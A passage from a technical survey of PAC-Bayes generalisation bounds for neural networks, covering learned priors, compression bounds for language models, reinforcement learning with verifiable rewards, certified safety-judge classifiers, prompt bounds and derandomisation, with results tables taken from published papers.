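kl( L_S₂(Q), L_D(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ) ) / (n − m).

The prior was learned without S₂, so it counts as fixed in advance with respect to those examples. The posterior may depend on both S₁ and S₂, because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once. The proof fails if the bound counts errors on S₁ or divides by the full sample size n, because the prior already depends on S₁.

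The recipe improves the certificate only if the divergence shrinks by a larger factor than the number of examples left for the bound. In the earlier example, with 60,000 examples, a training error of 3% and a divergence of 5,000 nats, the certificate was 15.4%. If half the examples go to the prior, the divergence must drop below about 2,500 nats to improve on this. A divergence of 500 nats gives a certificate of 7.2%.

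### The best prior for a given subset

The identity for the oracle prior carries over with S₁ held fixed. Take the average of the posteriors over every remainder that D could have produced alongside the same S₁. This average is the best prior that the subset allows, and with it the expected KL divergence equals

I(W; S₂ | S₁),

the information that the weights hold about the remaining data for someone who already knows the subset. Any other prior built from S₁ adds a mismatch term, as before.

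In the example with 1,000 Gaussian vectors of 1,000 coordinates, the oracle prior gave an expected divergence of 47.7 nats and limited the average gap to 15.4 points, compared with 95.1 for a wide prior around the true mean. A prior centred on the average of the first 500 vectors, with a variance of 0.011, requires no knowledge of the true mean. Its expected divergence is also 47.7 nats, but only 500 examples are left for the bound, so the limit on the gap is 21.8 points.

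The best possible prior based on those 500 vectors requires the true mean. It gives 24.4 nats and a limit of 15.6 points, slightly worse than the oracle prior on all 1,000 vectors.

### When it beats the oracle prior

Dziugaite and colleagues found the exact condition under which the best prior from a subset gives a lower linear bound, on average, than the oracle prior on the full data:

I(W;S)/n − I(W;S₂|S₁)/(n−m) > 2(1−β) E[ L_S₂(W) − L_S(W) ] + ( ln(1/δ)/n ) · m/(n−m).

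The left side is the drop in information per example when the bound leaves out S₁. The first term on the right is the increase in measured training error if the model fits S₂ less well than the rest of the data. The second is the increase in the confidence term from using a smaller sample, and it is very small unless S₁ contains nearly all the data. With n = 60,000, half the data in S₁ and δ = 0.05, it is 0.00005.

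The left side can be positive only if some examples influence the weights more than others. The training examples are independent, so knowing some of them never reduces the information the weights hold about another. If all examples have equal influence, the information per remaining example is at least as high as the information per example overall, as with the Gaussian vectors. The same holds on average for a subset chosen at random. A prior learned from a subset can beat the oracle prior only if the subset contains the examples that influence the weights most.

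When a model is trained by gradient descent, the best training points for learning the prior may be the earliest ones. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a modified version of a linear classification problem from Nagarajan and Kolter. Each input has a few coordinates that equal the label times a fixed vector, and 1,000 coordinates of pure Gaussian noise. The learner makes one pass through 100 training points. At step t, it multiplies the t-th input by its label, divides by t, and adds the result to the weights. After the last step, it adds Gaussian noise to the weights.

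Most of the input noise that accumulates in the weights comes from the first few points. Under the 1/t schedule, the first point accounts for 61% of the variance that the data add to the noise coordinates, and the first 24 points for 98%. Someone who knows those 24 points can predict the final weights quite accurately.

With the best β, the average linear bound has the form

R + C + sqrt( 2RC + C² ),

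where R is the training error on the points used for the bound and C is the information plus ln(1/δ), divided by the number of those points. This is never below 2C. With the oracle prior and all 100 points, 2C is about 1.1, so the bound is vacuous even for someone who knows the data distribution. With the best prior given the first 24 points, the bound is about 0.15, or 15%. The learner and its true error are the same in both cases.

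The example depends on the shrinking step size, and both of its priors require knowledge of D. It still settles a theoretical question, since most researchers had until then treated learned priors as a practical substitute for the oracle prior.

### Predicting where gradient descent will end

The distribution of the weights that SGD produces in a real network is unknown, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated the best prior. They centred the posterior on the SGD weights and gave the prior and posterior the same variance in every direction, so for a given variance the prior affects the bound only through the distance between the two centres. The best centre for the prior is the average of the final weights over all possible draws of the remaining data, with the subset, starting point and order of training examples held fixed.

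This average can be estimated by training a second network on the subset followed by fresh examples from the same distribution. Training the second network on the subset alone takes less computation. In both versions, the two runs start from the same weights and use the same examples in the same order until the subset is used up. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the fresh examples helped only when the subset was small. Once the subset held 40% of the data, the network trained on it alone came just as close to the final SGD weights.

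The bounds therefore use no examples beyond the training set. A learned prior gave the tightest bound for all three combinations of network and data set. The best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound, which Zhou and others obtained by compressing a network. The bound was looser when SGD ran to a lower training error, which suggests that the last stage of training moves the weights in ways that the subset used to learn the prior does not predict.

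Dziugaite and colleagues also trained the posterior to minimise the bound directly, which lets the posterior stay closer to the prior. For a fully connected MNIST network with 838,000 weights and a prior centred on the random starting weights, the bound was 30.3% and the test error 11.6%. Training the prior on 70% of the data reduced the bound to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10 the best bound was about 23%, for a randomised predictor with a test error of about 20%. Ordinary training of the same network gave a test error of about 16%.

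### Certificates close to the test error

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, got closer still. They trained the prior's centre by ordinary gradient descent on half the data (70% in some CIFAR-10 runs), using dropout to prevent overfitting. Starting from that prior, they trained a Gaussian posterior on all the data with objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. The table gives the tightest certificates they obtained, at 96.5% confidence.

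| Data and network | Prior | Certificate | Test error | Test error of the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random start | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% of data | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random start | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% of data | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% of data | 19.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
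| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% of data | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

Ordinary training reached test errors of 0.92% with the convolutional MNIST network and 14.1% with the 15-layer one, so these randomised predictors lose little accuracy. The learned prior accounts for most of the improvement in the certificates. A 2019 preprint by Rivasplata and others reported a 2.3% certificate on MNIST with a prior centred on random starting weights. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, and the 31.6% in the table, for the same architecture, is close to the 30.3% they obtained.

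In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) tried learning the prior from different shares of six data sets. They concluded that the best share may depend on the data set.

Without a learned prior, the CIFAR-10 certificates of García-Pérez and colleagues were 74% to 76%, and they note that networks of nine or more layers give vacuous bounds in this setting. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues had already reported 58.2% with a data-free prior over compressed networks in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), although García-Pérez and colleagues claim in their 2026 conference version to be the first with non-vacuous bounds of this kind. All of these figures are more than three times the 16.7% that a learned prior allows.

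### Routes that use the subset twice

This recipe leaves the examples in S₁ out of the bound. One remedy is to train the prior on all the data with an algorithm that reveals very little about any single example. In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy did this with Langevin dynamics, whose limiting distribution is differentially private, and added a correction to the bound for reusing the data. On MNIST, their tightest bound on the error was 21%, for a predictor with 12% test error. For a more accurate predictor, with 6% test error, the bound was 65%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that there was no privacy guarantee for a run of finite length.

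Another approach relies on the stability of the learning algorithm. If replacing one training example barely moves the weights, they stay close to their average over training sets. Rivasplata and others centred a prior on that average in 2018. Their bound doesn't require computing the average, because the algorithm's stability limits how far the learned weights are from it.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep the standard recipe and still count every example. Seldin, one of the paper's authors, describes the standard recipe as a leaky pipeline, because a prior trained on a few points gets the same treatment as one trained on many. Their remedy is to split the true error of the posterior into two parts:

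L_D(Q) = [ L_D(Q) − γ L_D(P) ] + γ L_D(P),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen without looking at S₂. The second part is a fraction of the prior's own true error. The prior came from S₁, but relative to an earlier prior that used no data at all, it is just another posterior. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound therefore covers it and may use all n examples. The part in brackets needs a bound computed on S₂, but it often varies less from example to example than the plain error, and a bound suited to such differences can exploit that.

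The same split then applies to the prior's error, and so on through a chain of priors. Wu and colleagues set γ to 1/2 and divided 60,000 MNIST images into eight batches, from 469 images up to 30,000. At the last step, the bound on the part in brackets was 7.4% and the bound on the previous predictor's error was 16.6%. The combined bound is therefore about 7.4% + 16.6%/2 = 15.7%, and the reported average over five runs is 15.8%.

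| Method | MNIST certificate | MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| The same, with a reference model | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Recursive, two batches | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Recursive, eight batches | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

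The reference-model method, from a 2019 paper by Mhammedi and others, bounds how much worse the posterior is than one fixed model trained on S₁, then bounds that model's error separately. It gives a tighter bound than the recursion does with two batches, but not with eight. All these certificates are far above the 2.8% certificate that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got on MNIST from an ordinary learned prior. The comparison is therefore evidence for recursion within one training set-up, and how much recursion would help when the prior is already accurate is still an open question.

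### Against a plain held-out test

In the table of certificates from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the prior's centre has almost the same test error as the final predictor. The posterior hardly moves from the trained prior, and for the convolutional MNIST network the KL divergence between them was only 0.0001 nats per example.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a bound with a prior learned from part of the data explains little. A PAC-Bayes bound covers only the learning between the prior and the posterior, and here nearly all the learning happened before the prior was fixed. In their experiments, they chose how far to move the posterior from the prior to get the best bound, and the best distance was often close to zero. The bound then reduces to a Hoeffding bound on a validation set. They also applied a plain Hoeffding bound to a prior's network, using the CIFAR-10 images that had not been used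 to learn the prior, and it matched or beat earlier certificates based on learned priors. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid learned priors on CIFAR-10 for the same reason, since they consider the method there equivalent to a train-test split with a more complicated procedure.

The published test errors allow a rough check. Suppose someone stops after training the prior and uses the remaining examples as a held-out set for the network at the prior's centre. The table gives the Chernoff bound for that network at 96.5% confidence, using the reported test error in place of the error on the remaining examples.

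| Network | Examples left | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out certificate for the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 15,000 | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 25,000 | 37.3% | 25.9% |

The posterior did move in the run shown in the last row. Training on the remaining half of the data cut the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, but the KL divergence rose to 0.06 nats per example, which made the guarantee much weaker. The held-out certificate is tighter in the other rows too, and there the PAC-Bayes predictor is at most 0.15 points more accurate than the prior's centre.

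Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a held-out set is better for anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee. They defend learned priors as a way to explain generalisation, since a held-out bound certifies that a network generalises without giving a reason. Their posterior is centred on the weights that SGD reached with all the data, so a small divergence between posterior and prior means that a fraction of the data already determines roughly where SGD will end, which is a form of stability. This answers part of the objection, because the posterior in those experiments can't simply stay at the prior. It doesn't explain why the network trained on the subset does well on the remaining examples.

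A practical argument for learning the prior from part of the data is that no example is used only for testing. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, call a method self-certified if it uses all available data both to train a predictor and to certify it. The certificate can also replace a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and this loosens the bound only slightly. Even 42 million candidate settings would add only 17.6 nats to the KL term.

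They tested this on four data sets with between 3,751 and 11,183 examples, removing up to 98% of the data at random. For the conventional networks, they held out 10% of the remaining data as a test set. The PAC-Bayes certificates were competitive with the test-set bounds when most of the data was kept, and clearly tighter when at least 75% was removed. With only 92 examples from a spam classification data set and 75 from a chemistry data set, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates were below 20% and 50% respectively.

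Part of that advantage comes from the size of the test set. Ten percent of 92 examples is nine, and a network that makes no mistakes on nine examples gets a certificate of 31% from the exact binomial bound. One mistake raises it to 46%. The PAC-Bayes method left 20% to 50% of the data for its certificate, or 18 to 46 examples. With 18 held-out examples and no mistakes, the binomial bound would be 17%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say that holding out 20% gave similar results. They suggest that differences in training strategy and data explain why Foong and colleagues instead found the binomial test-set bound tighter on synthetic tasks.

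## Compressed weights and description length

Learning a prior from part of the data lowers the KL divergence by moving the prior towards the trained weights. Compression lowers it by changing the trained model. If the model takes few bits to write down, a prior fixed before anyone saw the data can give it a reasonable probability. Most PAC-Bayes results on language models use compression.

### A posterior on one quantised model

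Computers usually store trained weights as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and quantisation rounds these to a short list of permitted values. The possible models then form a finite set, so a prior P can give each one a positive probability. The posterior can therefore put all its mass on one model h, in which case its KL divergence from P is ln(1/P(h)).

The usual prior comes from a code. Before seeing the data, we choose a way to write every model as a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If ℓ(h) is the length of the string for h, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the numbers 2^(−ℓ(h)) sum to at most 1. We can therefore use them as prior probabilities, which gives

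KL(Q||P) = ℓ(h) ln 2.

Each extra bit halves the prior probability and adds 0.69 nats.

A compressed file doesn't quite meet the condition on the strings, because the receiver also has to know where the file ends. The description therefore starts with the file's length C. The Elias delta code, one standard way of writing a whole number, needs

⌊log2 C⌋ + 2⌊log2(⌊log2 C⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1

bits for this, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is 11 bits for an 80-bit file and 28 for a file of a million bits, so it matters only for very small files.

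Papers in this area usually call this a Solomonoff prior and define ℓ(h) as the length of the shortest program that outputs h. That length can't be computed in general, but any actual code gives an upper limit on it, and therefore on the KL divergence, which is enough for a valid bound.

The bits-back argument does not shorten the description length of a single-model posterior, because the KL divergence includes the full code length of that model even when many others fit equally well. But the resulting generalisation bound applies directly to the model that someone will use.

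### Entropy and code length

Suppose that training is deterministic, so the training set S fixes the quantised weights W. Mutual information is the entropy of W minus the entropy that remains once S is known. The remaining entropy is zero here, so

I(W;S) = H(W),

where H(W) is the average of ln(1/probability) over the weights that training could produce. The identity for the average KL divergence connects this to the code. With single-model posteriors, the average KL divergence is the average code length times ln 2, so

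ln 2 × E[ℓ(W)] = H(W) + KL(Q̄||P) ≥ I(W;S),

where Q̄ is the oracle prior, the distribution of W over all training sets.

For example, suppose training produces one of four models with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits. A code with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits has the same average length and corresponds to the oracle prior. A code that uses two bits for every model is 0.25 bits longer on average. If training uses random numbers that don't depend on the data, some entropy remains once S is known, and the mutual information is below 1.75 bits.

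The limit set by file length is finite and easy to compute, whereas the mutual information for real-valued weights is infinite under deterministic training. An 80-bit file holds at most 55 nats of information about the training data, however large the model it modifies. With 3,000 examples, Xu and Raginsky's bound then limits the average generalisation gap to 9.6 percentage points. The true information may be far below 55 nats, for instance if training produces the same file for almost every training set.

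### An adapter of 80 bits

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned language models to classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. The usual way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each of its weight matrices. Even after quantisation and compression, the LoRA files took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

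Lamb and colleagues obtained much smaller files with TinyLoRA. It builds the change to each weight matrix from directions that the base model and a random seed determine, so training sets only how far to move along them. In the smallest version, one number controls all the changes within a layer. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, so fine-tuning produces 32 numbers. Each is rounded to −1, 0 or 1 and stored in two bits, for a total of 64 bits.

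The decoder multiplies these values by a scale to turn them back into weights. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer takes 512 bits, eight times as much as the values themselves. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for all 32 layers, a method they call LoRA-GT, which shrinks the file from 576 bits to 80.

The table turns both lengths into binary-KL certificates at 95% confidence, for 3,000 examples and a training error of 10%.

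| | A scale for each layer | One shared scale |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised weights | 64 bits | 64 bits |
| Scales | 512 bits | 16 bits |
| Stating the length | 16 bits | 11 bits |
| Total | 592 bits | 91 bits |
| KL divergence | 410 nats | 63 nats |
| Certificate | 32.3% | 17.7% |

In practice, a file also needs a few bits for the random seed and the settings that the researchers chose after seeing the results.

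A test set of about 127 examples with the same 10% error rate would also give a certificate of 17.7%, and one of about 22 examples would give 32.3%. So the 80-bit adapter gives the same guarantee as holding out about 4% of the data, but without holding out any.

### From image networks to whole documents

Wenda Zhou, Victor Veitch and others used compression in 2019 to obtain the first non-vacuous bound on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compressed a trained MobileNet, a small image network, and certified that its first guess is wrong on at most 96.5% of images, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. Sanae Lotfi's group lowered the bound to 93.5% in 2022. They trained only a short vector of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into a change to all the weights. They then quantised the vector and wrote it with arithmetic coding, which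 uses fewer bits for more common values.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues applied the method to networks with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on more than nine billion tokens of web text. They treated each document as one example because the tokens within a document depend on one another.

They also had to deal with the log loss, which has no upper limit. Their solution, prediction smoothing, mixes the model's prediction for each token with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

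smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V.

With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits and caps it at 18.9 bits. The bound multiplies its square-root term by the width of the range of possible losses, which is about 18.8 bits here. A larger α narrows the range but makes the predictions worse, and Lotfi and colleagues chose the best value after training.

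To make the models compressible, they combined LoRA with the random expansion from 2022 and trained from random initialisation. The best bound for the 124-million-parameter network was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound on its top-1 error was 96.4%. Quantisation and coding without this training method gave a vacuous bound of 70.8 bits per token.

Compression made the model with the best bound much worse at predicting text. Its validation loss was 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same network trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. Its bound still reflects more than word frequencies, because the bound on first-guess errors became vacuous when the group shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. Larger networks had bounds that were no worse, with 12.01 bits at 849 million parameters.

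### Single tokens as examples

A corpus has far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count each token as an example even though tokens are not independent.

For a model fixed in advance, the loss on each token minus the expected loss over all tokens that could have come next has mean zero given the earlier text. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sums. The proof applies Hoeffding's lemma to the last token given everything before it, then to the token before that, and so on back to the start. This bounds the exponential moment just as for independent examples. As in the earlier bounds, splitting the failure probability among models by their code lengths completes the proof.

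With billions of examples, less compression gave better bounds. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the heavily compressed training from the earlier paper gave a bound of 10.49 bits per token, while a milder scheme that builds each matrix from smaller blocks gave 7.65. Quantising OpenAI's published weights gave 7.61.

This made it possible to certify models that people use. Lotfi and colleagues took versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models that others had quantised to two bits per weight, and measured their loss on Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The last column of the table gives the square-root term for the first-guess error, calculated assuming exactly two bits per weight.

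| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound, first-guess error | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% | 6.4 points |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% | 8.7 points |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% | 20.1 points |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | |

The largest model fits the text best, but its description is ten times as long as the smallest model's, so its bound is the loosest. Versions of LLaMA2 fine-tuned for chat also have looser bounds, because the fine-tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text.

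These bounds guarantee less than the document-level ones. They limit the expected loss on a new next token, averaged over the contexts that occur in the sample, and don't cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee still requires generalisation, since many different tokens can follow the same context, especially at the start of a sentence. That is reasonable, but most people would want a bound for new documents. The restriction is more natural in antibody design, because biologists start from known sequences and change individual amino acids. Antibody language models with 94 to 377 million parameters had bounds of 1.6 to 2.4 bits per token, compared with 4.9 for guessing.

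Lotfi and colleagues also checked whether simple word statistics could explain the bounds by comparing GPT-2 with a Markov chain, a table of how often each token follows the previous k tokens. At k = 1 the table had the better bound, 10.5 bits against 11.1 for GPT-2. At k = 4 the table was so large that its bound was 22.4 bits, while a GPT-2 model limited to the same four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

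### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Many recent models get their reasoning skills from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to a training problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) proved compression bounds for this kind of training in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

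In pretraining, the weights determine the loss on a given text. Here the model samples its answer, so the reward for a given problem is random, and its distribution depends on the weights. A bound that holds for all models at once needs a single source of randomness that they all share.

The Gumbel-max trick samples tokens using noise that doesn't depend on the model's weights. To choose the next token, the sampler draws a noise value from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the model's score for that token (the logit divided by the sampling temperature), and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is picked with exactly the same probability as in ordinary sampling. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. The less likely token is picked only if its noise value is higher by more than 2.2,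 which happens 10% of the time. The problem, the noise values and the model together determine the answer.

The gap between measured and true accuracy then has two parts, one from the choice of m training problems and one from sampling only k answers per problem. Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each, which gives

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) sqrt( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ),

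where C is the length of the compressed update in bits. With 64 answers per problem, random sampling widens the gap by only an eighth. To save computing time, they measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training problems, which costs another 2.2 points.

The bound depends on the final model, not on how it was found, so Zhu and colleagues searched with a large model update and then certified a small one. They first trained a "teacher", a rank-64 LoRA update of the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a "student", a TinyLoRA update with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student generated. Finally, they rounded those numbers to five levels and compressed them. The last column of the table shows the gap between measured accuracy and the certificate, calculated from their formula at 95% confidence.

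| Domain | Training problems | Compressed update | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the guarantee covers some of the improvement from training. Part of that improvement may come from learning the required answer format, since the checker in at least three of the domains rejects correct answers in the wrong format. That would help explain why a few thousand bits are enough.

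Training the student by reinforcement learning without a teacher made the certificates about 15% worse on average. An ordinary LoRA update of the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every quantisation level.

The guarantee covers new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. It also covers tasks with several turns, such as querying a database before answering, if the environment responds deterministically or its randomness can be separated out the way the sampling noise is. It doesn't cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

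### Safety judges

Lamb and colleagues define an example as a prompt and a fixed model's response to it, and the judge decides whether the pair is safe. The certificate bounds the judge's error on new pairs from the same source. If the operator changes the model that writes the responses, its system prompt or its sampling settings, the distribution changes and the certificate no longer applies. Someone then has to label a sample from the new source and compute the bound again.

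They fine-tuned five safety classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four public benchmarks. They used each training set for both the fine-tuning and the certificate. The table shows the range over the five classifiers, with certificates at 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | Ordinary LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
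| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates were within about two points of the test error. Every certificate for ordinary LoRA was vacuous, even with 300,000 examples. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in every comparison, including those that scored the judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts.

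A certifiable judge is less accurate, though. On Egida, the LoRA-GT judges made about 1.3 to 2 times as many errors as the ordinary LoRA judges built on the same classifiers. Lamb and colleagues traced most of the drop in accuracy to the small number of trainable values, not to the rounding.

The best rounding precision depends on the sample size. Two bits per number gave the best average certificates on the two small benchmarks, and four bits did on the two large ones. With more examples, each extra bit adds less to the bound, so a shorter file no longer makes up for the errors that coarse rounding causes.

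Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with bounds from held-out data. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates when about 10% of the data was held out on the two smallest benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within three points of each other. A test set therefore usually gives at least as good a guarantee if a tenth of the data can be spared. Compression is more useful when there are too few labelled examples to set any aside.

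### Prompts

An even smaller change to a language model is to keep its weights fixed and search for a better prompt. The set of models is then the set of possible prompts, and a second language model can supply the prior through the probability it assigns to each one. The KL divergence is the negative log of that probability, so it is smaller for a short, natural prompt than for a long or strange one. Victor Akinwande and others introduced this method in 2023 and obtained bounds that were often within a few points of the test error, though they had around 10,000 examples.

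In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) computed generalisation bounds for prompts using 150 to 300 examples. The task was to detect hate speech in online comments with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automated search edited the prompt for 200 steps to minimise the bound itself.

Giving the language model some context before it scored a prompt improved the prior. The hand-written question "Does this input contain hate speech?" took 39.6 nats to encode with no context, and 26.9 after a short introduction saying that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow.

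With this prior, a search for accuracy alone found a long question with a description length of 83 nats, and its certificate was vacuous. The search that minimised the certificate chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a description length of 17.4 nats. That prompt had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a certificate of 46.8% at 90% confidence. The other prompts had test errors between 10.4% and 14.9%. Madras and colleagues note that the confidence intervals all overlap, so there's no clear evidence that the bound helped the search find better prompts.

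The 46.8% certificate from Madras and colleagues needs two corrections. First, they state the Tolstikhin-Seldin formula, which would give 61% for these numbers, but 46.8% matches the RTS formula, which is tighter and also a valid theorem. The binary-KL form would give 37%. Second, their search tests promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size of 160 depends on the data. Allowing for every possible sample size adds about 10 nats and raises the binary-KL certificate to about 43%, still a little below 50%.

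### When the base model is taken as given

A bound can certify a model with eight billion parameters by counting only 80 bits in the KL term. This may look like a trick, because the KL term leaves out the billions of bits that the base model takes up.

The guarantee is sound, and it limits the error of the complete judge, including the base model. The base model is part of the decoder that turns the 80 bits back into weights, so the theorem requires only that the base model doesn't depend on the examples used for the bound. The base model may depend on the distribution those examples come from, and the update can be this short because the base model has already learned a lot about safety. A base model trained without the examples holds no information about them, so only the update can overfit to them.

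Like bounds with priors learned from data, this bound gives only a limited explanation. It shows why fine-tuning didn't overfit, but not why the base model was good. The token-level bounds on LLaMA2 address that question because they count every weight, but they require more than a trillion tokens and apply only to the contexts in the sample.

The guarantee can fail if the base model has seen the evaluation data, because the prior then depends on the sample and the proof no longer applies. Suppose the base model memorised the correct labels of all 3,000 examples in the earlier case. The fine-tuned model then makes no training errors, and with an 80-bit update the formula gives a certificate of 2.3%, but the model's error on new examples could be 10% or 50%.

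Partial contamination does less harm if we know roughly how much there is. Suppose the base model saw at most 300 of the 3,000 examples and the other 2,700 are independent draws from D. In the worst case, all 300 training errors fall on those 2,700, an error rate of 11.1%. Computing the certificate on them raises it from 17.7% to about 20%. If the base model might have seen half of the examples, the same calculation gives about 34%.

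All three studies of small updates used public data sets that could have been in the base model's training data. BeaverTails, for instance, appeared in 2023, before Meta released Llama Guard 3. Lamb and colleagues state that the base model must be independent of the sample and that they know of no overlap. Zhu and colleagues, whose general-knowledge set includes widely used tests such as MMLU, don't discuss possible overlap. Bounds that count the whole model avoid the problem because their prior doesn't depend on trained weights. For a small update, the safest remedy is to compute the certificate on examples written after the base model's training ended.

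## Deterministic networks, and whether the bounds predict which models generalise

Compression gives a guarantee on the compressed model, which is fixed. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights gives a guarantee on a predictor that draws new weights for every input. Most people use the weights that training produced, without compressing them or adding noise. Derandomisation converts a guarantee on the randomised predictor into one on a fixed model.

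The simplest way to get a deterministic predictor is a vote. For each input, every model in the posterior votes for a label, weighted by its posterior probability. If the vote is wrong, models holding at least half of the posterior's probability are wrong on that input, so the vote's error is at most twice that of the randomised predictor. Dziugaite and Roy's best error bound of 16.1% on MNIST would become 32.2%. The vote is deterministic, but it combines many noisy networks and isn't the network that training produced.

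### One draw from the posterior

Another way is to draw weights from the posterior once and keep them. Let Q_S be the posterior that some rule, fixed in advance, assigns to the training set S. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw,

kl( L_S(w), L_D(w) ) ≤ ( ln( Q_S(w)/P(w) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* contains bounds of this kind, and Viallard and others developed them into a general framework in 2021 under the name disintegration. The proof multiplies exp(n·kl(L_S(w), L_D(w))) by P(w)/Q_S(w) and averages over weights drawn from Q_S. Q_S cancels, leaving an average over the prior, which is at most 2√n by Maurer's estimate. Markov's inequality, applied to the training set and the weights together, then gives the bound.

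This adds little to the certificate. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians of the same width, the log ratio has a mean equal to the KL divergence and a standard deviation equal to the square root of twice that divergence. For a divergence of 5,000 nats, the standard deviation is 100 nats. In the earlier example with 60,000 training examples and a training error of 3%, a draw two standard deviations above the mean raises the certificate from 15.4% to 15.7%. Someone who draws a hundred networks and keeps the best must divide δ by 100, which adds 4.6 nats.

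The network drawn from the posterior still contains noise. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the noisy network had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the trained one. The theorem gives no guarantee for the trained weights, because they are the centre of the posterior and the chance of drawing exactly the centre is zero.

### Smooth losses

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work out exactly what it costs to move to the centre. Let w̄ be the posterior's mean. Adding and subtracting the losses at w̄ in an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound gives

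L_D(w̄) ≤ L_S(w̄) + Ω + (the usual KL and confidence terms),

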